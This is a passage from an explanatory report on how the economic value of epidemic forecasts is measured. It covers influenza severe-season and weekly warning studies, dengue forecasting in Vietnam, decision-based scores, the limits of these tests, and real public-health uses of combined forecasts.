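Averaged over cost-loss ratios from 0.05 to 0.95, CU-BMA had the highest Value Score, at 0.47. ReichLab-KDE, which uses only data from past seasons, was second at 0.06. The other five individual models averaged between −0.10 and −2.60. The two models with the highest Value Scores had the two worst results on the logarithmic score that CDC used at the time.

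The paper's account of the combined forecast is inconsistent. The discussion section lists the combination among the models whose average value was negative because of large losses at small cost-loss ratios. That would be a serious weakness, because a small ratio means that the loss from being unprepared far exceeds the cost of preparing. But the results section describes the combination's value as close to zero at small ratios and positive above them, which would not give a negative average. It also describes the combination as equivalent to one of the Delphi models except at small ratios. That model averaged −0.10 because of its losses there, so a combination that avoided those losses would have had a higher average. The table of averages does not include the combination. The study therefore does not clearly support the claim that combining fails at small ratios, but it does not show that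 the combination beat CU-BMA either.

When only one season is severe, a single forecast can determine a model's score. The table below applies the Value Score to CU-BMA's published probabilities and to two imaginary forecasters over the same seven seasons. It uses a historical frequency of 0.32, the same value Gerlee and colleagues used.

| C/L | CU-BMA | Never warns | Always warns |
|---|---|---|---|
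| 0.05 | 0.67 | −2.17 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0 | −3.91 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −8.00 |

At a ratio of 0.05, being unprepared once costs as much as preparing 20 times, so a forecaster who never warns scores very badly. A model that gave the severe season a probability of 4%, and every other season less, would score −2.17 at this ratio. If it had given the severe season 6% instead, it would score a perfect 1. No one could tell from a single autumn whether a model that forecasts 6% is better than one that forecasts 4%.

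The score also depends on the historical frequency. One severe season in seven is a frequency of 0.14, less than half the 0.32 that Gerlee and colleagues used. At 0.32, an authority with a ratio of 0.2 would prepare every year. Over seven seasons it would spend 1.4 times the loss from one severe season, so even a forecaster who never warned would get a positive score. Gerlee and colleagues report similar results when they estimated the frequency only from earlier seasons.

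Later forecasts did not consistently have more value. Over the five weeks after the start of the season, value improved for CU-EAKFC-SIRS, the model with the lowest average, but got worse for LANL-DBM.

### Weekly warnings of rising influenza

A larger test with the same method gave a much better result for the combined forecast. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Forecast Accuracy and Economic Value of Forecast*, a master's thesis that Gerlee supervised, Blomster (2026) replaced the severe season with a weekly event. The event occurs if influenza-like illness rises by at least a chosen percentage, between 0% and 50%, over the next one to four weeks. For example, if 2% of visits are for such illness now and the chosen rise is 25%, the event occurs if the share reaches 2.5%. Using a weekly event provides many forecasts from each of nine seasons.

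The combined forecast and two versions of a single model, ReichLab-KCDE, generally had the highest value. The combined forecast's Value Score was positive or close to zero for most cost-loss ratios and sizes of rise. CU-BMA, the best model for severe seasons, had mostly negative scores. Since the two studies used the same score and many of the same models, much of the difference must come from the event being forecast, though some is probably due to chance.

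Rankings by value and by accuracy usually agreed. The combined forecast and ReichLab-KCDE were also among the most accurate, and CU-BMA was relatively inaccurate. Accuracy may therefore be a reasonable guide to value for routine weekly decisions, though it was a poor guide for severe seasons.

The benefit was smaller for the events an authority might fear most. The value of all the models generally fell as the chosen rise became larger and rarer. Some scores could not be calculated for rises of more than about 40% in one week, because such rises almost never happened. Forecasts from the same season also tend to go wrong together, so nine seasons of weekly forecasts contain less independent evidence than their number suggests.

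### Dengue warnings in Vietnam

Dengue control in Vietnam mostly starts after people have fallen ill, when teams spray insecticide near reported cases. In *Probabilistic seasonal dengue forecasting in Vietnam*, Colón-González, Bastos and colleagues (2021) describe a system designed to warn the authorities earlier. It combines a baseline that forecasts the same seasonal pattern every year with five models that use climate data. Models with smaller past errors get more weight. For each of the 63 provinces, the system forecasts monthly cases up to six months ahead and the probability that the number will pass an outbreak threshold.

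Colón-González and colleagues measured relative value with a formula like the Value Score, but their benchmark was an authority that has no forecast and either prepares every month or never prepares, whichever is cheaper. This is a better benchmark than the historical frequency in the influenza study, because a forecaster who never warns cannot score above zero.

In tests on data from 2007 to 2016, the combined forecast had value in 76% of provinces one month ahead, 73% two months ahead, 68% three months ahead and 65% four to six months ahead. It had no value in the northern provinces, where dengue is usually absent, so an authority there would do just as well with a fixed policy.

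These results support using a forecast, but they do not show that combining models helped with the decision, because Colón-González and colleagues did not report the value of each component model. The combination was more accurate overall, with an average error score of 73.4, compared with 79.8 to 81.5 for the five climate models. The five models and the combination all tended to forecast too many cases, and combining reduced this bias only slightly. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means the strongest over-prediction, the five models scored 0.48 to 0.50 and the combination scored 0.44.

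Colón-González and colleagues did not have the actual costs of prevention or of an outbreak, so they used a range of theoretical cost-loss ratios. They report their results as shares of provinces, so an official cannot tell from them whether the forecast is worth using at a particular ratio. They call their figures illustrative and suggest using them to choose provinces for a full economic study.

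### Other scores based on decisions

In *From metric to action*, Mills, Irons and colleagues (2025) presented a framework for measuring the value of epidemic forecasts to different decision-makers. They applied it to forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases and found that combined forecasts "often, but not necessarily" provided the most value. The most valuable forecast could vary with the decision-maker, event, place and time.

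A hub could also change how it measures accuracy. In 2023, Marshall and colleagues proposed the weighted contextual interval score, a version of the WIS intended to reflect how useful a forecast is in its setting. Gerding and colleagues point out that Marshall and colleagues justified the score informally and did not derive it from a decision. A better score therefore does not guarantee smaller losses for a particular authority.

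Bilinski (2025) starts from the recommendations, such as cancelling elective surgery or starting mpox vaccination, that follow when a forecast passes a threshold. Under this approach, a forecast error that reverses the recommendation matters much more than one that leaves it unchanged.

Weather researchers have suggested checking how closely the costs that users expect from a forecast match those they incur, which *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) calls decision calibration. In the 200-bed example, an authority that provides 251 beds expects an average cost of 70. If the true standard deviation is 60 instead of 40, the average will be about 117. Comparing expected and actual costs over many weeks could reveal that a combined forecast is too narrow, even if using it still leads to lower costs than using any component model.

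### What the tests leave out

All of these tests use hypothetical decisions. Researchers worked out what an authority would have done if it had followed the forecast exactly, but real officials also consider local reports, staffing and political pressure. A forecast that repeats what officials already know may score well without changing their decisions. Gerding and colleagues suggest comparing the allocations that experts make with and without the forecast.

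The tests also assume that the decision does not change the outcome. Gerding and colleagues limit their method to resources such as ventilators and oxygen, which treat patients who are already ill. The assumption is harder to defend for the influenza test, because its preparations include vaccination campaigns. A successful campaign could make the season mild, and the Value Score would then count the warning as a false alarm. Mosquito control creates the same problem for dengue forecasts.

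Transport costs would make some reallocations not worthwhile. Suppose an unmet need counts as a loss of 10 and moving a ventilator between regions counts as a loss of 1. Moving it is worthwhile only if the chance of a shortage is more than 10 percentage points higher in the region that receives it. If the ventilators are already spread around the country, the authority would not move any of them because of small differences between forecasts, and the advantage of a better forecast would shrink.

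The authority in the Omicron test also distributes its whole supply at once. A real authority could keep a reserve and send it where shortages appeared. This would reduce the harm from a poor forecast, but the authority would have to pay for storage and accept some delay. It might instead increase the total supply by moving money from other programmes.

Minimizing total unmet need may also be unfair. In the example with 250 units, both regions have an 84% chance of having enough, but expected unmet need is about four times as large in the less predictable region. If its needs are hard to predict because it has few laboratories and poor reporting, that neglect exposes its residents to more of the risk. The allocation score does not account for this.

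### Real decisions that used forecasts

Health authorities have used epidemic forecasts to allocate resources, but published accounts rarely show that they used a combined forecast or what difference it made. For *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (2026), Christen, Ombajo and colleagues surveyed 143 people and interviewed 13 about forecasts in the COVID-19 pandemic. In Malawi, forecasts helped officials choose sites for treatment centres and identify the townships likely to be worst affected. Officials in Madagascar used daily forecasts to adjust where ambulances were stationed and manage patient flow. In Iceland, a university team's projections helped justify a rapid expansion of intensive care.

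These cases show that forecasts can influence the kinds of decisions examined in the tests. But the cases come from participants' memories, and Christen and colleagues recruited mainly through professional networks, which may have favoured people already engaged with modelling. It is also unclear from the accounts whether the forecasts combined several models.

Chile's 2020 forecasts of demand for intensive-care beds are a clearer example of combined forecasting for capacity planning. They concerned the total number of beds, so the harm of a shortage relative to that of a surplus mattered.

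Australia's combined forecasts influenced policy in 2020–22. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that some of the resulting decisions directly affected transmission or the detection of cases, which makes it hard to measure the forecasts' value afterwards.

California's modelling team counts its work on the regional stay-at-home order of winter 2020 among its most influential, according to slides in the Center for Health Security's *June Summer Series 2026* (2026). That work involved modelling intensive-care capacity. The team's public website, which more than 100,000 people have visited, shows forecasts for the state, its regions and its counties. The team added health economics in 2025, which could help officials estimate the costs that a decision-based score requires.

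A published distribution gives limited help to an authority that does not receive it in a form it can use. In the survey by Christen and colleagues, 72% of respondents in high-income countries valued an explicit presentation of uncertainty, compared with 34% in lower-middle-income and 23% in low-income countries. In the two poorer groups, 47% said that colleagues did not understand the modelling methods, compared with 3% in high-income countries. Users who receive only a central estimate cannot choose a higher quantile to guard against shortages, however well the forecasters have combined their models. For them, a hub could publish how many beds or ventilators are needed for each of a few stated chances of running short.
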